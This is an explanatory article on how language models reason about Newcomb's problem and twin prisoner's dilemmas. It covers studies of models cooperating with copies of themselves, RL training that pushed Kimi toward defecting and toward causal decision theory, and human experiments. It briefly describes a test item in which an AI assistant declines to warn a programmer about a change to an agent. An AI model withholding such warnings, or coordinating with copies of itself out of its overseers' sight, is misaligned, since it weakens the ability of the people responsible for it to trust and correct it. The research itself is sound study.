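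They also describe two other studies from 2026. Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as they did. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected to share the other player's reasoning, not on whether the other player was the same model. An evidential player should make this distinction, since two copies of a model with different instructions may be poor evidence about each other. Meulemans and colleagues gave their models no similarity score, so the models had to infer similarity from records of earlier interactions. This is closer to the position of two real prisoners, who have to estimate q₁ and q₂ for themselves.

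### Capability and evidential reasoning

Models that are better at decision theory tend to favour evidential answers. Oesterheld and colleagues found this in December 2024 with a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions tested whether a model could work out what each theory recommends, and others asked for its own view. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarises their finding that models were more likely to take one box if they scored higher on the first kind of question or on general tests of ability. Anthropic later reported the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

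By 2025 nearly all language models took one box in the standard problem, and in a test that June every model did. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that models from early 2026 took one box, chose to smoke in the problem about Susan's lesion, and gave one third as the probability of heads in Sleeping Beauty. The simplest evidential theory recommends taking one box but not smoking. Doing both fits an evidential theorist who accepts the tickle defence for smoking, or functional decision theory, in which a player chooses as if their choice settles what every copy of their reasoning does.

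The scores on these questions are also less precise than they look. Cooper, who helped write the questions, found 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Evidential and functional decision theory agree on 13 of these, so a preference for the functional theory can't explain most of the exceptions. Another 16 questions lowered the evidential score without clearly measuring the model's own view. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more causally, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a causal answer, although someone who prefers evidential reasoning could also say no.

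It is tempting to conclude that better reasoners see that evidential reasoning is correct. But the correlation doesn't show that ability causes the preference, because more capable models have also had different training, and training can change a model's opinions about decision theory. An experiment with Kimi K2.6, described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, shows this clearly. The researchers trained Kimi by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards. Kimi played against a copy of itself with these payoffs:

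| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

If each copy cooperates with probability *p*, independently of the other, cooperating earns an average of 2*p* − 1 and defecting earns 2*p*. Defecting always earns 1 more, so training that compares the rewards for individual moves favours defecting. But each copy's average reward is *p*, so both earn less as they learn to defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more* reports that this training made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory, though it gave Kimi no new argument.

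### Whether either group treats the two problems as one

Most models take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in the prisoner's dilemma when nobody mentions similarity. These choices can be consistent, because a stranger's move may have no link with the player's. A better test is whether models cooperate once the link is strong enough, and six of the nine that Kundu and colleagues tested do.

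It is less clear whether GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku are consistent. If they take one box when facing a nearly perfect predictor, they have no obvious evidential reason to defect against a player who is 100 percent similar to them. But to be sure that they are inconsistent, researchers would have to give the same model versions both problems, with the same payoffs and reliability.

The tests with different sources of similarity suggest that even the cooperative models don't fully connect the two problems. If the problems are the same, a player who gives the same answers as the model to Newcomb-like problems should be much more likely to make the same move than a player with the same personality. Yet the models cooperated only slightly sooner when the similarity score came from Newcomb-like problems than when it came from most other sources. Kimi provides better evidence of a connection,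 since training it to defect against a copy also changed its answers about the theory that recommends taking both boxes.

For people, the evidence is less direct. Shafir and Tversky gave the same participants both problems and explained both results by quasi-magical thinking. But the results support Lewis only if the people who took one box were also the people who cooperated, and we can't tell this from the totals for each problem. People may also care about the other prisoner but not about the predictor, which would give even someone who accepts Lewis's argument about selfish players a reason to choose differently in the two problems.

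A direct test could use small amounts. In the Newcomb version, the transparent box would hold $1 and the opaque box $2 or nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs would be $3, $2, $1 and $0, which are the same four amounts. Each participant would play both games twice, once with a reliability of 0.7 and once with 0.9:

| Reliability q | Value of taking one box or cooperating | Value of taking both boxes or defecting |
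|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $1.40 | $1.60 |
| 0.9 | $1.80 | $1.20 |

Selfish evidential players would take both boxes and defect at 0.7, but take one box and cooperate at 0.9. Selfish causal players would take both boxes and defect every time. Anyone who changed their choice in only one of the games would be treating them as different problems.
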